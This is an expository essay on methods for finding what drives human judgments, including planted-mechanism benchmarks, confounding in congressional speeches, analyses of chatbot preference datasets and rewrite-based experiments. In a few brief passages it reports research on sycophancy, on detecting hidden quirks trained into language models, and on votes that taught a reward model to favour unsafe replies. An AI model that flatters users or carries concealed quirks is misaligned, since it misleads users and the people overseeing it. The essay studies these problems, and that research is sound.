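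The researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have hinted at them, and four published cases are a small sample. Still, thinking of these explanations evidently didn't require the tool's output. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always guess an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 tries. If so, the hard part is identifying it among the guesses.

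Shuffled and no-data controls can also lead to very different conclusions about the same generator. Yang and Shi gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the results of 100 small experiments before it proposed claims about one of their benchmarks. With the real results, 50% of its claims were true, compared with about 19% with shuffled results, which makes the real results look very helpful. But when they withheld the results, about 69% of the claims were true. The shuffled results had lowered the model's accuracy, which was highest when it relied on prior knowledge alone.

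The real results did lead to less predictable claims. To measure this, the researchers had a panel of other models estimate how likely each possible claim was to be true, without seeing any results. They adjusted these estimates to match how often such claims were true, and scored each set of claims as

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted probability. If the panel expects six claims out of ten to be true and seven are, R is 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.89 higher with the real results than with none. On the second benchmark the real results improved R by a similar amount without reducing the share of true claims.

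A researcher who only wants correct hypotheses may therefore do well to ask a model for its best guesses. The records matter more when she wants hypotheses that nobody would have guessed. The fairest baseline is then the generator's own guesses, because another model may know less. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet's claims did better than other models' expectations, but their advantage over Sonnet's own expectations was not significant once the researchers accounted for claims that recurred across runs.

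### Planted mechanisms

Nobody has a list of the true drivers of real judgments to check hypotheses against. Researchers can instead build a known rule, called a planted mechanism, into artificial data and hide it from the method they are testing. The rule behind the shoe purchases used to test HypoGeniC and the complexity rule used to test the gamble model were both planted.

HypoBench, a 2025 benchmark from which Sengupta and colleagues took five of their real-world tasks, also contains artificial datasets with planted hypotheses. The best model recovered 93.8% of the planted hypotheses in the simplest datasets but only 38.8% in harder ones. A high score on easy planted rules is therefore weak evidence that a method will find harder ones.

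*Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents a harder benchmark, OpenHypBench, with 351 planted mechanisms in 15 datasets. The column names and typical values come from real records on subjects such as shopping, education and health, but the outcomes follow artificial rules. Each dataset has at least a million rows and 53 to 65 variables. Some variables are decoys that correlate with a true cause but don't affect the outcome. The method being tested receives only the data and the name of the outcome. To check a hypothesis, the benchmark changes the named variable in the hidden model that generated the data and measures how the outcome changes.

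| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Precision here is the share of proposed hypotheses that passed this check, and recall is the share of planted mechanisms that the method recovered. HypAgent, introduced in the same paper, did best. After accepting a hypothesis, it removes the variation that hypothesis explains and searches what is left, to avoid repeatedly proposing versions of the same strong effect. Even so, more than half of its hypotheses failed the check, and it missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms.

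There were three types of misses. The examples below show how a method could miss a hypothetical planted rule that customers whose last purchase was more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave.

| Type of miss | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | 87 | The risk rises steadily with each day |
| Missed variable | 53 | No mention of the time since the last purchase |
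| Wrong size | 32 | The increase is ten points |

In 119 of the misses, HypAgent found a relevant variable but described its effect wrongly. Together with the 179 mechanisms it recovered, this means it identified a relevant variable for 85% of all the mechanisms. The scoring is strict, since a claimed effect has to be within 10% of the true one. The recall of 0.51 therefore understates HypAgent's performance for somebody who only wants to know which features matter. But the form of the effect can be essential to somebody who wants to act on the result, because a reminder sent on day 20 would be wasted if the risk changes only after day 47.

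### From planted rules to real judgments

A method that finds planted rules may still fail on real judgments. Planted rules tend to be easy to put into words, and the data usually include the variables they depend on. The factors behind real judgments may be harder to put into words, as grooming was in the mug shots, or may be missing from the data.

Planted rules may also resemble what a language model would guess anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms in OpenHypBench, and the methods based on language models used Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may partly explain why a language model that could not run code on the data still recovered a third of the mechanisms, while correlation mining recovered almost none. A control in which the model sees no data would show how many mechanisms it can recover by guessing.

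The most direct evidence on whether success with planted behaviours carries over to unplanted ones comes from research on language models' own behaviour. In earlier studies, researchers trained models to have a hidden quirk, and tools that read a model's internal states helped an investigator find it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. A predictor read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, and this held for predictors from three companies.

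They suggest that a planted quirk is easy to spot because it looks foreign to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and the hard part is seeing that it matters. They also cite a method for making models' explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the question, but only two points on ordinary questions. Human judgments are a close parallel, though none of this evidence is about them. Every reply has a length, for example, and an investigator can notice it without knowing that it drives people's choices.

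Failure on planted rules is more informative than success, because a method that cannot find a simple rule in clean data is unlikely to do better with real people. The test is more relevant when researchers keep the real items and replace only the judgments. In the invented comparison, a researcher could keep all 1,000 pairs of replies and generate artificial picks that favour the longer reply 70% of the time, regardless of empathy. Length and empathy would overlap in the texts as much as before, but she would know the right answer. If the method still finds a preference for empathy, she has no reason to believe the same finding about visitors' real picks.

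## Correlation and confounding in preference data

HypotheSAEs produced the hypothesis that "I ask unanimous consent" indicates a Republican speaker. The hypothesis had a p-value below 0.001 and passed a test on held-out congressional speeches, but it was wrong. Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase indicates a speaker from the majority party, whichever party that is. Members use it to speed up routine business, most of which the majority party controls. About 95% of the speeches in the dataset came from sessions with a Republican majority, so the phrase also predicted Republican speakers.

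A hypothetical example shows how the error can go undetected. Suppose majority members use the phrase in 10% of their speeches and minority members in 2%, regardless of party. The dataset has 20,000 speeches, 19,000 of them from Republican-majority sessions, and each party gives half the speeches in every session.

| Sessions | Speeches with the phrase | By Republicans | By Democrats | Republican share |
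|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 1,140 | 950 | 190 | 83% |
| Democratic majority | 60 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| All | 1,200 | 960 | 240 | 80% |

A random split puts the same mixture of sessions on both sides. Each half would have about 600 speeches with the phrase, about 480 of them by Republicans, so the hypothesis would hold up on the held-out half. If a researcher instead searched the Republican-majority sessions and tested on the others, the result would reverse, because Republicans gave only 10 of the 60 speeches with the phrase in those other sessions.

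The phrase is also a weak predictor, despite its p-value. A rule that labels a speech Republican if it contains the phrase and Democratic otherwise would be right 53.6% of the time in the invented data. Sengupta and colleagues report about 53% accuracy for the real phrase on a random split.

### Choosing what to control for

Controlling for the session, the obvious remedy, would not change the gap in the invented data. Republicans use the phrase in 9.6% of their speeches and Democrats in 2.4%, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The gap is 8 points within Republican-majority sessions and −8 within Democratic-majority ones. Averaging these in proportion to the number of speeches gives 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 8 = 7.2 points.

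A regression that controls for whether the speaker belonged to the majority finds no remaining association between the phrase and party. Majority speakers use the phrase in 10% of their speeches and minority speakers in 2%, whichever party they belong to.

ExperiGen's agents reached this result in six steps. They confirmed the correlation with party, then found that the phrase came mostly from members whose role was to move business along, and that majority speakers used it about 3.2 times as often as minority speakers. Next, they noticed that few speeches came from Democratic-majority sessions. They then ran a regression with both variables, in which the coefficient for majority status was 0.28 and the coefficient for party was 0.02, which was not significant. Finally, they found that Democrats used the phrase more in the 103rd Congress, when they held the majority.

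The last step is the most convincing. Within a single session, party and majority status divide the speakers in exactly the same way, so a regression can separate them only by comparing sessions with different majorities, which here meant relying on about 5% of the speeches. It is also unclear whether the main dataset included sessions with different majorities, because Sengupta and colleagues date it to 2005–2007 in one place, when Republicans held both chambers, and to the 104th–109th Congresses in another. The reversal in the 103rd Congress doesn't depend on which dates are right.

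HypotheSAEs had the same information, because the researchers had added the session and its majority party to the text of each speech. But it has no step that checks whether a correlation holds under both majorities. By its developers' own count, ExperiGen still kept one spurious hypothesis about the speeches, compared with three for HypotheSAEs.

### Relationships that change direction

If the invented speeches had been split evenly between the two kinds of session, both parties would have used the phrase in 6% of their speeches. A search of the whole dataset would have found no link between the phrase and party, although the phrase would still have been a good clue to party within any one session. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole dataset differs from the relationship within each of its groups, and may have the opposite sign.

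Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, adapted HypotheSAEs to handle such cases. The researcher names a variable that may matter, such as the time period, and the program uses it when selecting features. One version adds interaction terms, so that the regression computes

βz + δc + γzc

for each feature z, where c is 1 in one group and 0 in the other. The effect of the feature is β in the group where c is 0 and β + γ in the group where c is 1. With balanced sessions and c = 1 for a Democratic majority, β would be positive for the phrase, and γ would be negative and about twice as large. The program would keep the phrase, and the coefficients would show that its meaning depends on who has the majority.

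The other version subtracts each group's average from the feature and the outcome, so that only differences within groups count, then gives small groups more weight. This helps when a large group hides a pattern in a small one. It can't find a pattern that reverses between groups, because the opposite effects cancel. With the original 95% to 5% mixture, reweighting would give the gaps of 8 and −8 equal influence, and the program would correctly reject the phrase as a sign of party.

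Xu and colleagues planted differences in summaries of congressional bills and scored how closely each method's hypotheses matched them, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Direction reverses between groups | Relevant group is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HypotheSAEs selection | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Interaction terms | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Language model shown texts with group labels | 0.22 | 0.06 |

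Each version helped only with the problem it was designed for, so a researcher needs to look at the groups separately before choosing one. The language model that only read sample texts did badly even when the prompt labelled the groups. Evidently, telling a model about a possible confounder does not work as well as including it in a regression.

The evidence from real data is thinner. Xu and colleagues searched congressional speeches for hypotheses while accounting for whether each speech discussed policy or procedure. Two scholars gave an average helpfulness rating of 3.25 out of 5 to the hypotheses that only the new method produced, and 2.75 to those that only the ordinary method produced. Each average covers only two hypotheses. Xu and colleagues warn that their methods can't discover which variables matter, correct for variables that nobody named, or show causation. In their example,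 language about national parks predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, and a researcher who hadn't thought of geography would not have controlled for it.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, or WIMHF, Movva and colleagues looked for patterns of this kind in seven datasets that developers use to train chatbots. They concentrated on five:

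- LMArena has votes by visitors to the website formerly called Chatbot Arena.
- HH-RLHF, published by Anthropic, has choices by crowdworkers.
- PRISM has choices by annotators who were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion.
- Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction as PRISM but produced the replies differently.
- The Reddit data treat the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one.

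Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness could dominate those choices.

A measurable preference concerns a feature that differs between the two replies often enough for the choices to show whether people care about it. An expressed preference concerns a feature that also predicts the choice. A strong driver of human judgments can be absent from the results because the replies never differed in it. For example, if both replies to every prompt are equally secular, the data can't show whether anyone prefers secular replies.

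What a dataset can measure depends on how its creators generated the replies. PRISM sampled from 21 language models, and its replies differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four replies expressing "diverse values", so they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Developers can check how the replies differ before paying people to choose between them.

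Once they had found and named the features with a sparse autoencoder, Movva and colleagues estimated a separate regression for each one:

Pr(first reply wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is positive if the first reply has more of the feature and negative if it has less, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. Movva and colleagues also convert each β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often the model predicts a reply will win when it has more of the feature than the other reply, if the difference in length stays the same.

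Length is the only control, so a feature's estimated effect may still be partly due to another feature. As a partial check, Movva and colleagues ran a joint regression on the ten strongest features for each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 features remained significant. Most of the features therefore carry some information that the other nine in their regression lack. The check doesn't rule out confounders outside those ten features.

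### What people chose

The table gives some of the largest or most informative effects, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
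| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's users voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, they found that one reply usually refused a toxic request and the other fulfilled it. Visitors to LMArena vote on replies to their own prompts, so these votes came from people who had asked for the toxic content. The votes are therefore poor evidence of what other users would want.

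To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark the same dozen features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their prompts and replies as well as in the people judging them, so a reversal doesn't show that those people have different tastes. Still, a developer who mixes the datasets may be training a model on contradictory signals.

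The direction of a preference can also differ between people in the same dataset. For Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate coefficient, drawn from a normal distribution. The coefficients for prose instead of lists had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The average annotator preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

The result for sustainability is a good example of confounding. The model had instructions to express diverse values, so it brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it, and annotators probably rejected those replies because they were off topic. When one user asked for help building a website, the losing reply began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Another user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event and got advice about thrift shops. A general dislike of environmental concern seems a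 less likely explanation, since 75% of annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. One annotator choosing among replies about restaurants in Barcelona even praised a reply for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients.

A researcher could test this explanation by rating each reply's relevance and adding that rating to the regression, or by looking only at prompts about the environment. If Movva and colleagues are right, the penalty for mentioning sustainability should shrink or disappear. This matters in training because a model that learned to avoid sustainability in general would do so even when a user asked about it.

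### How much the features account for

Completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a set of hypotheses accounts for, requires an estimate of how predictable the choices are. Movva and colleagues got theirs from a reward model, a language model that they fine-tuned to predict which reply people would choose. The table compares its AUC with that of a regression on the autoencoder's features:

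| Dataset | Autoencoder features | Reward model | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

Since guessing has an AUC of 0.5, the average AUCs give a completeness of (0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5), or 65%. Movva and colleagues report 67%, which is the average of the five separate percentages. That is impressive for a method that describes each pair with about four active features.

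But the figure depends on the reward model. LMArena's 93% is high partly because the reward model did poorly there, and a better predictor would lower it. A larger reward model did no better on Community Alignment, which is somewhat reassuring.

The 67% also comes from the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. Across all seven datasets, these values had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the marks an annotator model made from the descriptions. Someone with only the descriptions would probably predict people's choices less accurately.

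A feature can also add to completeness without driving judgments, as empathy did in the invented comparison. The sustainability feature adds to completeness on Community Alignment regardless of what annotators objected to.

### Written reasons and expert ratings

Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a reply. WIMHF didn't use these reasons, so Movva and colleagues could compare them with its features. For 5,000 pairs, they had GPT-5 judge whether the annotator's reason mentioned any of the roughly four features that were active for that pair. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random inactive features.

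The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is weaker evidence that the features drive judgments than it seems, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction. If the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator wrote "I really liked the discussion of AI", that counted as a match. A feature could therefore have the wrong sign in the regression and still match every time.

The baseline was also easy to beat, because it used inactive features. The two replies hardly differ on these, and people seldom explain a choice by something both options share. The result therefore shows that the features describe differences that annotators noticed. A harder baseline would use features that were active for the pair but didn't predict choices. If those matched the annotators' stated reasons just as often, the agreement wouldn't show which differences affected the choices. Even a perfect match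 would be limited evidence, since people can be wrong about their reasons.

Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate the 47 features that remained significant in the joint regressions. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The raters judged whether a concept helped them understand what humans prefer and whether they would explore it further, but they had no way to check whether it was true. The 47 features also included no decoys. Movva and colleagues reasonably describe the exercise as a basic "sniff test".

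### What relabelling the votes showed

Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not cause people's preferences, but add that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them". This is a good defence of the method for its main purpose, because a developer who wants to know what a model will learn from the data needs to know the correlations, including the misleading ones. Someone who wants to know what users care about also needs evidence about which features cause their preferences.

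Movva and colleagues showed that the correlations affect training. They took the LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model on the altered data. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, which requires a reward model to pick the best of several replies to each question. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores on other subjects, such as mathematics, hardly changed.

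The experiment changed the votes and measured the effect on the reward model, but the original voters and the replies they read stayed the same. The result is good evidence that these votes had trained the reward model to favour unsafe replies, and that the feature is useful for finding such votes. It can't show that voters were reacting to the refusal itself. If they had chosen the other replies because those were more specific or more entertaining, swapping the same votes would have had the same effect on the reward model.

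When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ranking with the swapped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Developers may have good reasons to make such a correction, but the swap replaced the voters' preferences with the researchers' own, so the new ranking no longer measures what voters preferred.

### Features that a language model suggests

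An older approach begins with a list of plausible features. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human feedback rewards chatbots for telling users what they want to hear. They used Claude 2 to brainstorm features, such as whether a reply was more empathetic or agreed more with the user's beliefs. GPT-4 then compared the replies in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF on 23 features, and a single regression related all 23 to the annotators' choices. Agreeing with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

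Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, had a language model read batches of chosen and rejected replies and propose concepts that might explain the choices. This invites rationalisation, because the model knows which reply won, but a regression then tests the concepts. It gives each concept a weight in domain d of

β(d) = b + s(d)

where b is the part that all domains share and s(d) is the adjustment for that domain. Penalties push both parts towards zero unless they improve prediction. A concept such as concealing information can then matter for questions about safety and hardly at all for recipes. If a concept helps in one domain and hurts in another, the adjustments can show it, whereas a single weight would average the two.

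| Study | Source of the features | What else is in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 2 brainstormed them | The other features on the list |
| Movva and colleagues | An autoencoder found them and GPT-5 named them | The difference in length |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed them after reading the choices | The other concepts, with weights that vary by domain |

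A brainstormed list can omit something that nobody expects, such as the penalty for sustainability. But Sharma and colleagues' list did surprisingly well, correctly predicting 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a preference model with 52 billion parameters. That is 97% of the preference model's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, whereas Movva and colleagues' features reached only 30% completeness on HH-RLHF.

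The two figures use different measures, different parts of the dataset and different reference models, so the true difference may be smaller. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 read the user's messages as well as the replies, whereas the autoencoder used only the replies. Nobody can tell from a reply alone whether it agrees with the user. Consistent with this, Movva and colleagues raised the AUC of an embedding-based predictor on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674 by adding information about how the prompt and reply relate. Another reason may be that some of the brainstormed features were very broad. For example, it is easy to predict that people prefer the "better written" reply, but this explains little about their judgments.

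### How correlated features share credit

Putting many features into one regression helps separate their effects, but works badly when two features nearly always occur together. In the invented chatbot comparison, the empathetic reply was longer in 800 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose instead that it was longer in 980, and that the longer reply still won 70% of the time because visitors cared only about length.

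The 980 pairs show that a long, empathetic reply beats a short, neutral one. They can't show which of the two features is responsible, and only fix the sum of the two coefficients at 0.85. Dividing that sum between length and empathy depends entirely on the other 20 pairs. On average the longer reply will win 14 of them, but it could easily win three more or three fewer:

| Wins for the longer reply, out of 20 | Coefficient on length | Coefficient on empathy |
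|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 17 | 1.29 | −0.44 |

Three votes out of 1,000 are enough to make empathy look attractive or off-putting. A result at least this far from 14 would occur by luck about 22% of the time. In an ordinary linear regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

compared with uncorrelated features. The factor is 1.25 when the empathetic reply is longer in 800 pairs (ρ = 0.6) and about 3.6 when it is longer in 980 (ρ = 0.96).

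When two features are strongly correlated, a regression can predict well even though their individual coefficients are nearly meaningless, because the sum of the coefficients is stable. A method that keeps only some features, as HypotheSAEs does, may keep whichever of the two happened to fit slightly better.

Sharma and colleagues had this problem with two of their features, agreeing with beliefs the user had stated and agreeing with beliefs the user had only implied. The estimates of the two effects had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair. They thought the separate estimates might be unreliable, so they reported only the combined effect. This is sensible when the features are close in meaning. A combined effect of empathy and length would be less useful, because a company needs to know which to change.

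### When a control does harm

A control can also fail because the researcher has measured it badly. In the original comparison, the empathetic reply is longer in 80% of pairs. If the record of which reply is longer is wrong in a random 20% of pairs, empathy and recorded length each agree with true length 80% of the time, so the regression gives both a coefficient of 0.37. The researcher would report that empathy matters even after controlling for length. Word counts are rarely this inaccurate, but an annotator model's marks for relevance or politeness can be.

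Other controls remove a real effect. Suppose users like replies with worked examples because the examples make the replies longer and more thorough. A company that added examples would win more votes. But a regression that held length fixed would compare replies with examples to equally long replies without them, and might find no difference. That regression tests whether people like examples for some reason other than length, rather than whether adding examples would win votes.

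Holding length fixed also makes some features hard to interpret. In WIMHF's results for Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while the nearly identical "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. Because the regression includes word count, each coefficient depends on what the feature captures besides length, which is unclear from either description.

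Controlling for a variable can even make an irrelevant feature appear to drive judgments. Suppose a company has 400 replies, 100 for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and warm or cold. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of accurate replies and 30% of inaccurate ones, and don't care about warmth. A researcher controls for "overall quality", scored by an annotator model that gives one point for accuracy and one for warmth. Among the 200 replies with a score of one, every warm reply is inaccurate and every cold reply is accurate. The warm replies get a thumbs-up 30% of the time and the cold ones 70%, so warmth appears to lower the thumbs-up rate by 40 percentage points. Statisticians call a variable like this score a collider because two other variables, here accuracy and warmth, both affect it. Controlling for any broad rating that the features themselves influence could have the same effect.

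The safest controls are usually things settled before the reply was written, such as the user's prompt or the date, because the reply can't have influenced them. Length is harder to classify. If warmth takes extra sentences, part of a warm reply's length comes from its warmth, and controlling for length removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the warm replies are longer because they come from a model that writes longer replies in general, the control is needed. The votes alone can't show which is the case, so researchers should report the estimate both with and without the length control.

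## Changing the feature and observing the choice

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change the supposed driver of a judgment, hold the rest fixed and observe the judgment. For example, a company that wants to know whether warmth wins votes can write warmer replies, show them to some visitors but not others, and compare the votes, instead of trying to infer the answer from old votes. If the company decides at random who sees which version, the two groups of visitors will be alike on average, so any difference in votes too large to be due to chance must come from the replies.

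Random assignment does not, however, make the replies alike in everything but warmth. In some choice problems, an experimenter can easily change one thing at a time, such as raising the sure payment in a gamble from $27 to $28 and leaving every other number alone. Making a reply warmer means adding or changing words, which changes other features too.

### Rewriting one reply

Suppose a user has just missed out on a job and asks whether to request feedback. The table gives a neutral reply and three rewrites.

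| Version | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes. Email the recruiter within a week and ask one specific question, such as which skill they found missing. | 19 |
| Warm | I'm sorry, that must be a real disappointment after all the work you put in. Yes. Email the recruiter within a week and ask one specific question, such as which skill they found missing. | 34 |
| Warm, same length | I'm sorry, that must hurt. Yes, email the recruiter within a week and ask which skill they found missing. | 19 |
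| Neutral, longer | Yes. Email the recruiter within a week and ask one specific question, such as which skill they found missing. Recruiters often get many such messages, so a short and polite email usually works best. | 34 |

The first rewrite adds sympathy, but it also adds 15 words, delays the answer, uses the first person, and implies, perhaps wrongly, that the user worked hard. If visitors care only about length, as in the invented comparison, this version will beat the neutral one 70% of the time, even in a perfectly randomised experiment. Adding the sentence would win votes, but the company would be wrong to conclude that sympathy was the reason.

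The second rewrite is as short as the neutral reply, but it loses some of the meaning. The missing skill was originally one example of a question to ask, and it is now the only question. The third rewrite adds 15 words without sympathy, but visitors may like the advice in them for its own sake.

Each of these comparisons is flawed in a different way, so the company should run all of them, on many prompts and with various expressions of sympathy. If length explains the votes, replies of equal length will split them evenly, and a longer reply will beat a shorter one regardless of warmth. If warm replies win at both lengths, length cannot be the whole explanation.

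### Handling imperfect rewrites

"Make this reply more empathetic" could mean adding an apology, a compliment or a question about the user's feelings, and each might affect votes differently. *Compared to What?* (2026), which discusses experiments that edit language-model prompts, calls such an intervention ill-defined and takes three remedies from the causal inference literature. Researchers can specify the change so tightly that the remaining variation doesn't matter, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or establish when an average over the versions is meaningful.

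It also recommends comparing the effect with that of a rewording that keeps the meaning the same. If changing "email the recruiter" to "send the recruiter an email" moves the vote by three points, a four-point effect of sympathy is weak evidence that sympathy matters.

Careful instructions can prevent some side effects. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tests whether language models that review scientific papers favour certain writing styles. Asking a model only to imitate a style could introduce stereotypes or alter the science, so the prompts list which linguistic properties to change and which content to preserve, and require the rewrite to keep the original's length and structure. The researchers check both the content and the style before giving the text to any reviewer model.

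*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses one copy of a language model to rewrite transcripts of company calls and a second copy to check the rewrites. The second copy scores the original and the rewrite for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flags invented figures. This is inexpensive, but the second copy may overlook the same changes as the first, so people should check at least a sample.

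*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort the certainty of claims they rewrite, includes an example of a human check. In it, 129 people compared pairs of texts that made the same scientific claim, one by a person and one by a model, and said which sounded more confident without being told who wrote each. The company could ask raters the same question about its replies, and also which reply seems clearer or more useful. If the warm versions sound less certain, for example, it should rewrite them before counting any votes.

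A different approach accepts that rewrites have side effects and tries to cancel them. *RATE* (2024) estimates how an attribute affects the scores of a reward model by rewriting each text twice. A language model first turns a warm reply into a neutral one, then turns the result back into a warm one. The estimate compares the two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original:

effect = average of (score of second rewrite − score of first rewrite)

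Suppose a plain neutral reply scores 1, warmth adds 0.3, and the language model always tidies up the prose, which adds 0.5.

| Text | Warm | Tidied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 1.3 |
| First rewrite | No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |

The original scores 0.2 lower than the first rewrite, which makes warmth look harmful. The second rewrite scores 0.3 higher than the first. Both rewrites are equally tidy, so this difference is the true effect of warmth.

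The method works for side effects that occur whether a rewrite adds or removes the feature. It would not separate empathy from length, because a model that adds words to create warmth will probably cut them to remove it, so the instructions would still have to hold length constant. *RATE* was also built for reward models, whose scores only predict what people will like. But a company could use the same design with people by letting visitors vote between the first and second rewrites.

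### An automated experimenter

Choice problems made of numbers avoid most of these difficulties. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, a program that proposes theories and uses such problems to test them on people without a researcher intervening. As in the task Binz and colleagues used, participants choose the better of two fictitious products based on ratings from experts of known reliability. AutoCog can change one expert's rating from 4 to 5 without changing anything else on the screen.

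A researcher supplies the task, the limits on possible experiments and two starting theories. Each theory consists of a description in words and a program that makes choices. AutoCog then repeats four stages, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for all the language-model agents:

1. Two agents each defend one theory. Each proposes an experiment in which its own theory should predict better than the other, and a statistic that would show the difference. AutoCog simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to tell them apart, with a p-value below 0.01. An agent has up to three attempts at an experiment and four at a statistic for each. If all of them fail the check, AutoCog uses the last one anyway.
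2. AutoCog recruits 25 people online for each of the two experiments. Each person makes about 96 choices.
3. It simulates both theories on all the experiments so far and compares the results with what people did. Another agent decides which theory to change, and whether to replace it or only rewrite its program.
4. An agent makes up to ten attempts at the change. AutoCog keeps a new version only if it comes closer to the human results across all the experiments.

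The third stage draws each simulated person's parameters at random from ranges specified in the theory, instead of fitting them to each participant's choices. This makes overfitting harder, though the agents can still adjust the ranges after seeing the results.

### Known strategies, odd strategies and noise

Jagadish and colleagues first replaced the participants with programs that followed a known strategy. For each of 24 pairs of products, they compared the percentage of choices a theory predicted for product B with the percentage the program made. The theory's error was the mean of the squared differences, with percentages written as proportions. A theory that predicts 50% for every pair can't have an error above 0.25.

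The hidden strategies included take-the-best, a simple count of the ratings in a product's favour, and a weighted sum. In each case AutoCog started from two other theories. The starting theories had an average error of 0.066, and the better of the two final theories in each run had an average error of 0.0025.

A language model could have recalled these three strategies from textbooks, so the researchers also tried six odd ones:

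| Hidden strategy | Error |
|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B | 0.003 |
| Repeat the previous answer | 0.005 |
| Choose at random | 0.014 |
| Follow the least reliable expert who distinguishes between the products | 0.065 |
| Follow only the least reliable expert, and otherwise guess | 0.141 |
| Choose against the majority of the three ordinary strategies | 0.214 |

For the first four, AutoCog found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs. Jagadish and colleagues say it can also match the behaviour of the last two if it runs for 20 cycles instead of five, but errors of 0.141 and 0.214 are large. The results still show that AutoCog can return theories that psychologists don't already favour.

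AutoCog's own experiments contributed to this success. With randomly generated experiments, it still found take-the-best, but it never found the repeating strategy or the strategy of following the least reliable expert who distinguishes between the options. With its own experiments, it found the first of these in all three runs and the second in two. Three runs are few, but it is plausible that the choice of experiments mattered, because an experiment can't help decide between two theories that predict the same choices in it.

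Noise made the true mechanism harder to recover. When coin tosses replaced three-quarters of the choices, a language-model judge rated the final theories' mechanisms as 0.53 similar to the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.70 without noise. When coin tosses replaced all of the choices, AutoCog settled on theories equivalent to guessing. In one such theory, simulated people guessed on at least 90% of trials and otherwise leaned slightly towards the product with more approvals. Its name, "Random Choice / Minimal Effort", suggests a motive, but the theory correctly predicted that choices would be almost entirely random.

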